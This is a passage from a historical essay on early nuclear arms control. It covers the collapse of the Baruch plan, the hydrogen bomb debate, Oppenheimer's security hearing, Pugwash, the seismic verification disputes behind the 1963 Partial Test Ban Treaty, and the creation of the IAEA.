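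This vote took place in the Commission, though Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place it in the Security Council. The Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) cabled that evening that the Commission had approved the report, and Kihss (1946) reported the same in the *New York Herald Tribune* story *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. OSTI's *International Control* dates the vote to 31 December, the date printed on the report itself.

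No country had a veto in the Commission, so the two abstentions could not stop the report there. The Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. Under the report's own terms, control also could not begin until every country necessary to its success had ratified the treaty. The vote of ten to none was a diplomatic victory for Baruch, who resigned a few days later, but it did not bring a treaty any closer.

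### How the talks ended

OSTI calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947". In June 1947 the Soviet Union made a more detailed offer, under which nations would keep their own plants and an international commission would inspect them periodically and investigate suspected violations. The Western majority rejected the offer for much the same reason the American consultants had rejected inspection without international ownership.

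In May 1948 the Commission reported a deadlock and proposed suspending its work. The Ukrainian delegate, Dmitri Manuilsky, told the UN Security Council in June that this was meant to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on eliminating atomic weapons. The Soviet Union then vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's reports. In November the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan and asked for more talks. Some delegations wanted to discuss quotas for producing atomic materials, but a Soviet draft directive from that month called quotas useless without a ban on weapons. The Commission suspended its work at the end of July 1949, a month before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

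### How the scientists' groups reacted

Baruch's appointment dismayed the people who had written the American plan. Oppenheimer turned down an invitation to be Baruch's scientific adviser and later said that he gave up hope on the day of the appointment, though he kept this to himself at the time. The scientists' groups generally supported Baruch's proposals in public because the proposals kept the Authority. Many scientists disliked the emphasis on punishment and the veto, but in June and July 1946 their federation was still busy with the domestic bill in Congress.

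As the talks stalled, some of the best-known scientists looked for other ways to reach the Soviet Union. In the autumn of 1947, Einstein wrote an open letter to the UN General Assembly in favour of world government. Four prominent Soviet scientists publicly replied that such a government would serve American capitalism. That June, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had put a clock on its cover with the hands at seven minutes to midnight.

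Leo Szilard wrote a letter to Stalin, but American law forbade private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments, and the Justice Department refused him permission to send it. He published it in the *Bulletin* in December 1947, and Stalin did not reply. Szilard proposed that Stalin speak to the American people in regular broadcasts, and that the American President do the same for the Soviet people. He hoped that each public would then see what a general settlement might look like. The idea resembled Bohr's belief in openness and had the same weakness, because it relied on Stalin to let a foreign leader address the Soviet people freely.

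### Why the negotiations failed

The simplest explanation for the failure of the negotiations is that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe find that he was fully committed to building one from August 1945, did not greatly fear an arms race, and opposed foreign inspection on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". The first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946, five days before the Commission voted.

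Soviet archives support this view but do not quite prove it. The historian David Holloway discusses papers from Stalin's personal files in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* includes cables to Stalin from Vyacheslav Molotov, the Foreign Minister. On 27 October 1946 Molotov described his planned speech on the veto, the bomb and general disarmament, and on 7 November he suggested adding an international control body, set up through the Security Council. The two men clearly followed the talks closely, but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable. Most of the papers date from the last three months of 1946, so they cannot show how Stalin would have answered a better or earlier offer.

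The United States was also reluctant to give up its bombs. Officials counted on the bomb to deter the large Soviet army in Europe, and many expected it to help them in other disputes. They felt little urgency because they thought the American monopoly would last for years. As late as 1948, Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. In July 1946, while the delegates were discussing how to abolish atomic bombs, the US Navy and its partners tested two of them at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

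The veto took up much of the debate but probably did not decide the outcome. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the real choice would be whether to go to war with it, whatever the voting rule. Wallace argued that the other signatories would be free to act in any case. The Commission similarly noted in its report that a grave violation might justify self-defence under the Charter. Baruch had told the public that the veto issue was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise. The Soviet Union saw the veto as its only protection in a Council full of American allies.

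A deeper problem was how much each country would have to reveal. In simplified form, an agreement can satisfy both sides only if inspectors can detect a secret arms programme with no more access than a country can allow without exposing itself to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe take this argument from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman.

In 1946 *v* was very high, because inspectors would have had to search the whole Soviet Union for mines and plants. *s* was also very low, because the main protection for Soviet plants was that the Americans did not know where they were, and several American generals favoured using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. The small American stockpile, which held thirteen bombs at the end of 1947, made the problem worse, because a country with few bombs has more use for an accurate list of targets. The Americans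 had a milder version of the same problem, because opening their own programme would have revealed how few bombs they had.

This explanation is more convincing than one based on the veto dispute, because it would have applied to any plan that relied on thorough inspection. It also explains why the scientists' agreement in September had so little effect. They had shown that control might be technically feasible, but the access it required was a danger to the country being inspected.

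### Whether control could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Better policymaking in Washington would probably not have changed the result. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, military parity between the two countries, or leaders who worried much more about the long-term danger of an arms race. They also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome.

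An earlier case supports their pessimism. At the Dumbarton Oaks conference of 1944, where the Allies planned the United Nations, the Soviet delegation itself raised the possibility of an international air force. The governments settled for a promise to lend national forces to the Security Council. They were reluctant to hand over important weapons even before the atomic bomb and Baruch made agreement harder. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* covers attempts to put aviation and atomic energy under international control, and is reviewed in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), an essay on technology and international law.

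The strongest argument that the two sides missed a chance for agreement rests on a smaller bargain than either proposed. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why Baruch's plan let the United States keep making bombs through most of the process. Washington could have offered to stop production when the ore survey began and to drop the dispute over punishment. The Soviet position also shifted somewhat. Molotov said in December 1946 that the veto would not apply to the inspectors' daily work, and the Soviet offer of June 1947 resembled the inspections that many countries later accepted. In December 1945, the State Department had a more flexible plan that allowed later stages to begin before earlier ones were complete, but Truman made Secretary of State Byrnes restore the stricter wording.

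Such an offer would have been worth making, since a pause in production would have done the United States little harm and would have tested Soviet intentions. It might have led to some inspection of declared plants, but it is much less likely to have prevented a Soviet bomb, because Stalin would have had to stop a secret programme that was already succeeding, and no known document suggests he considered doing so.

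Bohr's 1944 proposal had the advantage of coming while the Soviet programme was still small. But Stalin had distrusted foreign inspectors since before the bomb existed, and nobody made him the offer, so there is no evidence of how he would have responded.

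## The hydrogen bomb, the security hearings and the test ban, 1949-1963

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly and started an argument in Washington over whether to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The scientists who advised against it were overruled, and some opponents of the arms race later lost their security clearances. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Scientists had worked for this treaty both as government advisers and as protesters. It controlled much less than the plans of 1946 would have, but each country could check that the others were complying without sending inspectors onto their territory.

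### The advice against a crash programme

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy isotope of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse. Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the idea at Los Alamos, wanted an all-out effort to build one. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to pursue it. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none endorsed the effort, according to the committee's report to Lilienthal (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

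The advisers were not against nuclear weapons as such. In the same report they wanted the Commission to study ways of making more bomb fuel, and to work harder on atomic bombs for the battlefield. They also gave a concerted hydrogen bomb programme a better than even chance of success within five years. What they objected to was the size of the weapon. They expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area. The second range follows from the first, because the area that a blast destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy:

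- 100^(2/3) ≈ 22
- 1,000^(2/3) = 100

The committee thought that smaller hydrogen bombs could never compete with ordinary atomic bombs on cost. It therefore judged the weapon by its largest versions, which nobody could use without killing a vast number of civilians. Its forecast about smaller bombs was wrong, because engineers later built hydrogen warheads of a few hundred kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) that were light enough for missiles.

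Six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the United States should never produce the hydrogen bomb, which might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. They hoped that American restraint would set an example.

Fermi and I. I. Rabi used stronger language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more conditional. They wanted the President to declare the programme wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought the United States could very probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

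The Fermi-Rabi proposal avoided the main difficulty of 1946, how much access inspectors would need. The committee believed that nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb would work without exploding one, and American aircraft had just detected the Soviet atomic test from debris in the air. The majority's hope that the Soviet Union would respond to American restraint was weaker. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken such restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Stalin might have rejected a pledge too, but asking for one would have risked little, and a panel under Oppenheimer returned to the idea in 1952.

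### Truman's decision and the physicists' reply

On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had directed the Commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal had argued for a wider policy review first, but Acheson, by then Secretary of State, and the Secretary of Defense favoured going ahead. The advisers had asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement about the weapon, but their report stayed secret until the 1970s.

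Four days later, twelve physicists led by Hans Bethe, the wartime head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, issued a statement at a meeting of the American Physical Society in New York. They called the hydrogen bomb a means of exterminating whole populations and said no nation had the right to use it, however just its cause. They asked the United States to promise never to use it first. This was a retreat from the advisers' position, since it accepted that the country might build the bomb. The government made no such promise, and Bethe later worked on the weapon.

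The debate also divided the scientists. The political scientist Robert Gilpin, whose account the Federation of American Scientists summarises, called it their first major schism. Some still put international control first. Others, including Oppenheimer, accepted atomic bombs as a means of containing the Soviet Union but wanted limits on their power. Teller and Lawrence thought an arms race was unavoidable until the United States and the Soviet Union settled their political differences. Officials could now find an eminent physicist to support almost any policy on the bomb.

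### Bohr's open letter

Niels Bohr, who had failed to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt during the war, made his case for openness to American officials again in 1946 and 1948. On 9 June 1950 he published it as an open letter to the United Nations. The UN negotiators had treated access to other countries as one part of a control scheme, but Bohr argued that openness had to come first, because no government would trust such a scheme until it knew what the others were doing. He wanted the United States to begin by offering full mutual openness about social conditions, industry and military preparations.

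Bohr thought the offer worthwhile even if the Soviet government refused it, because refusing would amount to admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause. His argument therefore depended less on Stalin's goodwill than it had in 1944. But he still had no answer to the Soviet fear of revealing targets to the United States, which had roughly 300 atomic bombs by 1950.

Bohr also refused to join the Stockholm appeal, a communist-led petition against nuclear weapons. Aaserud explains that Bohr objected to any approach that did not start from a full exchange of information. Bohr's open letter to the United Nations had little effect at the time, and the Korean War began sixteen days after it. The letter did not appear in Russian until October 1985, as Suvorov (1985) notes in *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*. That month, a conference on Bohr's "open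 world" met in Copenhagen. According to Cochran, an American arms-control advocate, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov told an American colleague there that foreigners could set up seismometers around the main Soviet test site.

### What advocacy cost

In March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Un-American Activities Committee called Edward Condon, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Condon had helped to defeat the May-Johnson bill, and the subcommittee's chairman, J. Parnell Thomas, had fought the McMahon bill. Truman defended Condon and investigators cleared him more than once, but he left the government in 1951. The Navy restored his clearance in 1954 but suspended it again within months, after newspapers reported the decision.

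The FBI kept files on many scientists, and its file on Einstein had more than 1,400 pages. In 1952 the State Department refused a passport to Linus Pauling, a chemist who campaigned against the bomb. Such measures could damage a career without any finding of disloyalty.

Oppenheimer's case did the most harm to scientists' standing as advisers. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered Oppenheimer cut off from secrets, and the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December. A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. Much of the evidence concerned his left-wing associations before the war and a false story he had told security officers in 1943. But the board also questioned him at length about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and Teller testified that he would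 prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands.

The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. Its majority said it relied on his character and associations, not his opinions. That is hard to accept entirely, because the charges arose partly from his opinions on the hydrogen bomb. The FBI had listened in on his conversations with his lawyers. In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the Secretary of Energy, vacated the decision, saying the Commission had broken its own rules.

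The scientists' groups were shrinking too. At its height the federation had about 3,000 members. In November 1949 its *F.A.S. Newsletter* still carried a call from some of them for the United States to stop offering its UN plan on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Briggle's *Federation of American Scientists* says members then turned to defending colleagues' civil liberties and asked less often for a say in policy. The federation had about thirty chapters in the 1950s and only two by 1970, and its annual budget fell to roughly $7,000. Besides persecution, Briggle cites the government's hiring of more scientists as a cause. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, scientists regained access to the White House, but as advisers whom the President chose. Eisenhower set up a President's Science Advisory Committee whose members included Bethe, Rabi and Bacher.

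### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died. Nuclear weapons were now endangering people in peacetime, which gave scientists a second chance to be heard by the public.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted an appeal that Einstein signed days before his death. Russell released it in London on 9 July 1955 with the names of eleven signatories, most of them physicists, though Bohr did not sign. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It welcomed agreements to give up nuclear weapons but held that countries would build the weapons again once war broke out, so governments had to renounce war itself. More practically, it asked scientists from both sides of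 the Cold War to meet.

Twenty-two people from ten countries, including Szilard and Rabinowitch, met in July 1957 at Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had a house. Seven came from the United States, three from the Soviet Union, and others from Britain, Japan, China and Poland. They discussed the hazards of fallout, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibilities of scientists. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1944, organised the conferences that followed.

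Pugwash participants were supposed to speak for themselves, not for their governments. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, show that they were not fully independent. The Communist Party controlled who came from Czechoslovakia, and the Chinese government directed its delegation. At times the American participants kept in close touch with the White House, partly to impress their foreign counterparts. American critics called Pugwash a communist front, while Soviet hardliners said it served Western imperialism. Its ties to governments weakened its claim to independence but also made it useful, because a suggestion made at a conference could reach people able to act on it.

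### What seismographs could detect

By 1957 the American and Soviet governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. Eisenhower wanted scientists to settle how to verify a ban before any political talks, and Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, reluctantly agreed. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958. Explosions in the atmosphere and the oceans are easier to detect than those underground, because they produce sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris that instruments can pick up far away. A deep underground test may release no debris, and then only its seismic waves can be detected.

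Seismographs record many more earthquakes than bombs, so monitors have to identify the cause of a tremor as well as detect it. In 1958 the experts accepted only one method of distinguishing explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the ground at some stations should first move down. The method works only if enough stations get a clear signal above the background noise.

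The experts had data from a single underground nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton American shot called Rainier. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical talks, describes three designs for a monitoring network.

| Proposal | Size | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 control posts, plus existing earthquake stations | Spacing based on hearing explosions in the air |
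| American | About 650 stations | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographs, plus ten ships | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more |

The conference adopted the British compromise. It estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like 5-kiloton explosions. The delegates did not agree on how to handle these events. The West wanted an on-site inspection after every unexplained event, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member. Even so, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, welcomed the finding that supervision was technically possible and proposed negotiations. The three nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn.

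### The dispute over small explosions

In January 1959 American negotiators reported that a new series of underground tests had produced weaker signals than expected, which meant that many more earthquakes would resemble a bomb of a given size. The negotiators thought the Geneva network could reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, rather than 5.

Scientists from both sides met again in November to argue over the data. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), traced the dispute through the verbatim records. The Americans related an explosion's seismic magnitude *M* to its yield *Y* in kilotons by *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*. The Soviets left out some of the data and got *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. For a 1-kiloton bomb, the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2.

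That gap mattered because earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude. A difference of 0.55 therefore multiplies the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions by about 3.5. Because the two sides also disagreed on other points, the Americans counted 25,000 earthquakes a year above the level of a 1-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets counted 3,000 in their final report.

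The Soviets had a reasonable case for leaving out some readings, because layers deep in the Earth bend seismic waves away from a "shadow zone" roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the source, where signals are unusually weak. They had a much weaker case for rejecting the American data on the grounds that the seismographs did not exactly match the model agreed in 1958. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was desirable. He found no evidence that either side was arguing in bad faith.

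Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, argued that a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity would push on the walls without crushing the rock, which might weaken its seismic signal as much as 300 times. A 300-kiloton explosion could then look like one of 1 kiloton. Bethe presented the theory alongside Latter, although Bethe wanted a test ban and Latter did not. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to cheat. Small experiments with chemical explosives later supported the principle but suggested a smaller reduction. Making the cavity was also difficult. American planners expected that even one for a 100-ton shot would take a year and cost $3.2 million, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it.

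Later seismologists found that the official American estimates had been far too pessimistic. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the true number at approximately zero. One reason was that rock varies from place to place. In 1960 both governments considered banning only underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and the formulas they report give very different yields for that limit:

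| Formula | Where it applies | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| *M* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y* | Nevada, as American experts then thought | About 19 kilotons |
| *M* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | Nevada, as measured later | About 10 kilotons |
| *M* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | Main Soviet test site, as measured later | About 2.5 kilotons |

The proposed limit would therefore have been much stricter for the Soviet Union than the Americans realised.

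### Why the treaty left out underground tests

The dispute eventually narrowed to how many inspections the Soviet Union would accept each year. In 1961 the United States asked for twenty and the Soviet Union offered three. Khrushchev explained why in a remark quoted in Time's *Russia*: "You cannot sneak spies into our bedroom." By early 1963, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the United States had lowered its request to seven, while the Soviet offer was still three.

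In 1962 the Americans expected 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union at magnitude 4.75 or above. If inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would give them roughly a 20 to 30 per cent chance of going to the site of one secret test, and those four extra visits would raise it to 47 to 70 per cent. The inspectors would still have to find the evidence. Seven visits would have been a better deterrent, but a government planning a series of tests would have run a serious risk with either number. The chances were much lower for smaller explosions, because they could be mistaken for far more earthquakes.

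Domestic politics made the gap harder to close. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and Teller was telling Republican congressmen that the Soviet terms amounted to an unpoliced halt to testing. Richards and Zavales think a comprehensive ban would have lacked the votes even if the negotiators had agreed on a number. The Soviet Union had also damaged trust in 1961 by suddenly resuming testing with a series it had clearly prepared in advance.

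The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, the part of a ban that required inspectors. Eisenhower had suggested this in 1959, and the United States and Britain proposed a draft in August 1962, but Khrushchev refused to leave underground tests unrestricted until 2 July 1963. The negotiators in Moscow tried once more for a comprehensive ban and abandoned it within days. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August, has five short articles and no provisions for verification, which left each country to rely on its own instruments.

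The 1963 test ban treaty solved the problem of fallout, at least from the three countries that signed first, but it did not end the arms race. Governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground explosions as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, yet there was no treaty banning all tests until 1996.

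### How much the scientists contributed

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) attributes arms control to an American "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy they want adopted. He argues that American experts worked out the ideas, their government chose them as a basis for negotiation, and the Soviet Union gradually adopted them. His main case is the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles.

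The test ban fits this account less well. Eisenhower's science advisers gave him an alternative to Teller's views, and in 1958 Bethe's panel told him that a ban would bring large political advantages at little risk. But the scientists at the 1959 talks disagreed despite their common grounding in physics. Adler allows for disagreement by treating the community as several factions with common ground, which is realistic but makes it harder to say what evidence would count against the theory.

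The political scientist Matthew Evangelista looks instead at contacts between the Eastern and Western blocs. Abrams (2001), reviewing his book *Unarmed Forces*, finds a powerful case that such networks influenced Soviet policy, including Khrushchev's policy on the test ban. The clearest example comes from a Pugwash conference in London in 1962, where three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismographs, nicknamed "black boxes", that could operate in the Soviet Union without foreign staff. Within months the Soviet government had adopted the idea at the official talks and named possible sites. The scientists had changed the Soviet position, but the United States still insisted on inspections, and the final treaty contained no black boxes.

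Public protest better explains what the treaty covered. Pauling's petition for a test ban, released in 1958, was signed by 11,000 scientists from 49 countries, and the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, founded in 1957, grew to about 25,000 members. After the heavy testing of 1961 and 1962, scientists also warned about radioactive iodine in milk. The treaty stopped almost exactly the tests that spread fallout, and the protests faded once governments had signed it. Wittner, in *Nuclear Protest Movements*, credits public protest with helping to bring about both the 1958 halt to testing and the treaty.

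Barth, and Richards and Zavales, give weight to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war and made both more willing to compromise. But the crisis cannot explain the treaty's terms, since the Western draft of that August was already nearly the same as the final version. It also did not settle the inspection dispute, which went on for another eight months. The crisis more convincingly explains why, in 1963, Khrushchev and Kennedy accepted a bargain that had been available for some time.

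Fallout was therefore probably the main influence on what the treaty banned, while the crisis helped determine its timing. Scientists influenced the treaty's scope by explaining the danger of fallout to the public. Their long technical negotiations contributed less, because they focused mostly on underground tests, which the treaty left out. Detecting tests in the air required little of that work. A National Security Council working group had already judged American instruments excellent at identifying Soviet explosions of 10 kilotons or more at or above the ground.

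The contacts had a clearer influence on missile defence. Von Hippel recalls in *Arms Control Physics* that American scientists told Soviet colleagues in 1964 that such defences would not work against a determined opponent. The Soviet participants in Pugwash did not at first accept that each country should leave itself open to retaliation, and the Americans spent years persuading them before the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972.

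## The founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency and what its inspectors check

The 1963 test ban did not cover mines, reactors or enrichment plants. Since 1957, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna has had the job of monitoring them. It helps countries use nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. It does not own any country's plants, and the worst penalty it can impose by itself is to withdraw its help. In these respects it is closer to the Soviet offer of June 1947, under which nations would have kept their plants and admitted inspectors, than to the Atomic Development Authority.

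### From Oppenheimer's panel to Eisenhower's speech

In the spring of 1952 the State Department asked five consultants to think again about disarmament. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, John Dickey of Dartmouth College and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment. By September they were unsure whether to write a report. According to a memorandum in the Truman Library, they feared a leak, particularly because newspaper columnists such as the Alsop brothers would keep prying until they had the contents.

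The State Department's Disarmament Panel gave its report, "Armaments and American Policy", to Acheson in January 1953, days before he left office. He passed it to his successor, John Foster Dulles, and it also went to Eisenhower's National Security Council, as the blogger johnw recounts in *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel*.

The panel mainly advised the government to tell Americans how quickly both sides' stockpiles were growing. It saw little use in the UN disarmament talks and did not propose an international agency. In July 1953, Oppenheimer made a similar case for candour about nuclear weapons in public, in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*. He also called for closer work with allies and better defences against attack, and argued that secrecy was making policy worse.

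Eisenhower liked the idea of candour, and his staff spent months drafting a speech about the danger of nuclear war. In an article for the IAEA, the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich describes how the drafts gradually shifted from fears about nuclear energy to hopes for it. The proposal for an agency came late and was Eisenhower's own, so the panel helped bring about the speech but contributed little to its proposal. Oppenheimer could not help with the next stage because Eisenhower had ordered, five days before the speech, that he be denied access to secrets.

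In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, Eisenhower proposed that the main nuclear powers give uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new agency, which would guard it in a "bank" and distribute it for medicine, agriculture and electricity. He presented the small size of the first contributions as an advantage, since the powers could begin without first agreeing on worldwide inspection, the issue on which the 1946 negotiations had failed. He also hoped the bank would start to shrink the arsenals, but that required governments to give material away faster than they made it, and American production was expanding rapidly.

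The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), an internal draft, acknowledges that Eisenhower's speech also served to counter the Soviet campaign for a ban on the bomb, which had been winning over world opinion. It also notes that Eisenhower did not explicitly mention safeguards, but describes the need for them as implicit in his plan.

### The Soviet objection

The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss the agency unless the United States also discussed a pledge never to use nuclear weapons. Molotov raised a more serious objection in a note to Dulles on 27 April 1954. He argued that power stations running on uranium make weapon material as a by-product, so an agency that spread them would increase the world's supply. The modest contributions to the agency's bank of nuclear material would not reduce the arsenals.

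Molotov was right about the physics. At one gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat, a fairly small 100-megawatt reactor running all year would make 36.5 kilograms, enough for almost six Nagasaki-type cores. The United States answered in May and July that ways could be devised to prevent diversion, though it had not yet worked them out, and that some peaceful uses needed no weapon-grade material. It also said that the agency was never meant to control weapons, which was hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's hope of reducing the stockpiles.

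American officials had nonetheless been considering inspection. According to a 1954 State Department record, the planned agency's authority to verify its fuel implied a right to inspect. The *Report for Atomic Energy Commission*, an early sketch of safeguards, combined accounts of all material with guards and inspectors, and suggested limiting most power reactors to uranium enriched to no more than 5 per cent. It also proposed mixing radioactive tracers into the fuel so that inspectors could follow it. The idea resembled denaturing but was more modest, because a tracer only makes stolen fuel easier to find.

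In September 1954 the Soviet government said it was ready to examine American ideas on diversion. It wanted no privileged position for any group of states, and it wanted security questions to go to the Security Council, where it had a veto. In November it dropped its demand that a pledge come first, and pointed out for the third time that peaceful reactors could add to the supply of bomb material. Experts from both sides discussed the problem in August 1955 but did not settle it. By then Moscow had decided to join, partly because it did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear energy worldwide.

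### The Geneva conference and the statute

Scientists played a more direct role in the conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy that the UN held in Geneva in August 1955. *Proposed Scientific Conference* (1954), a memorandum in the papers of the US Atomic Energy Commission, shows that I. I. Rabi drafted the conference's prospectus. More than 1,400 delegates came, and Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic programme, presided. Congress had relaxed the secrecy rules of the 1946 Act in 1954, so Americans could publish a great deal about reactors.

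The conference gave Soviet and Western physicists their first real chance in years to compare results. It achieved some of the openness Bohr had wanted, though only for the civilian side of a dual-use technology, which included methods for extracting plutonium from spent fuel.

Diplomats were drafting the agency's statute at the same time. The first draft, dated 22 August 1955, came from the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Australia, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa. All eight had advanced nuclear programmes or uranium to sell. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India then joined them, and the twelve countries agreed on a new draft in April 1956.

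Countries with neither reactors nor uranium had no direct part in the talks until a conference of 82 states met in New York that autumn. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American negotiators, explain in *Atoms for Peace* that the drafters had given most of the power to a Board of Governors on which the supplier countries were sure to be strong. The General Conference of all members controlled the budget. Burma and India had already complained about being left out, and Indonesia warned against repeating the industrial revolution's division between "haves" and "have-nots".

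The conference adopted about half of the amendments it voted on. One, from Indonesia and Pakistan, let the General Conference decide matters that the Board referred to it. It passed by 63 votes to 1 with 14 abstentions, but the Board kept control of most decisions. Delegates approved the whole text unanimously, seventy states signed it on 26 October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* quotes Bechhoefer's later remark that "the most significant feature of the negotiations was that they succeeded." They succeeded in large part because the statute required far less of the great powers than Baruch's plan would have.

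### What the statute contains

| | Atomic Development Authority, 1946 | IAEA, 1956 statute |
|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | Authority owns or leases the dangerous ones | Nations keep them |
| Bomb fuel | Authority makes all of it | Members may deposit some |
| Research on atomic explosives | Authority only | None |
| Inspection | Searches for secret mines and plants everywhere | Covers projects the agency helps and any that members submit |
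| Response to a violation | Seizure of a plant warns other countries | Board withdraws help and reports to the Security Council and General Assembly |
| Existing bombs | Abolished in the end | Unaffected |

The statute combined promotion and control in one body. The agency would help members use nuclear energy and ensure, "so far as it is able", that the help served no military purpose. The consultants of 1946 had also wanted a mixed body, partly to attract good scientists. In the 1950s the combination was mainly a trade, because few countries would have volunteered for inspection without getting something in return.

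An organisation that promotes reactors has a reason to play down their dangers. The United States split up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 so that one agency would not both promote and regulate nuclear power. The IAEA has kept both jobs. It is hard to point to a case in which its promoters overruled its inspectors, but the arrangement meant that a country could expect help with its nuclear programme as a benefit of membership.

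The fuel bank, the centre of Eisenhower's proposal, never took the form he described. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but the agency handed out very little of it. Uranium proved plentiful, and customers preferred to deal directly with a supplier. By the end of the 1950s, Washington had made direct agreements with about forty countries. The agency opened a fuel store in Kazakhstan in 2019, but only as a reserve for power stations whose normal supply fails.

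### India's case against intrusive safeguards

Bhabha led the opposition to strong safeguards at the 1956 conference, with Soviet support. He argued that safeguards would apply only to countries that needed help, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could build what they liked, including bombs, without admitting inspectors. He objected most to a clause that would have let the agency decide what happened to the plutonium a country made in its own reactors. India planned to use plutonium as fuel, so he thought the clause would give the agency control over the country's economic future.

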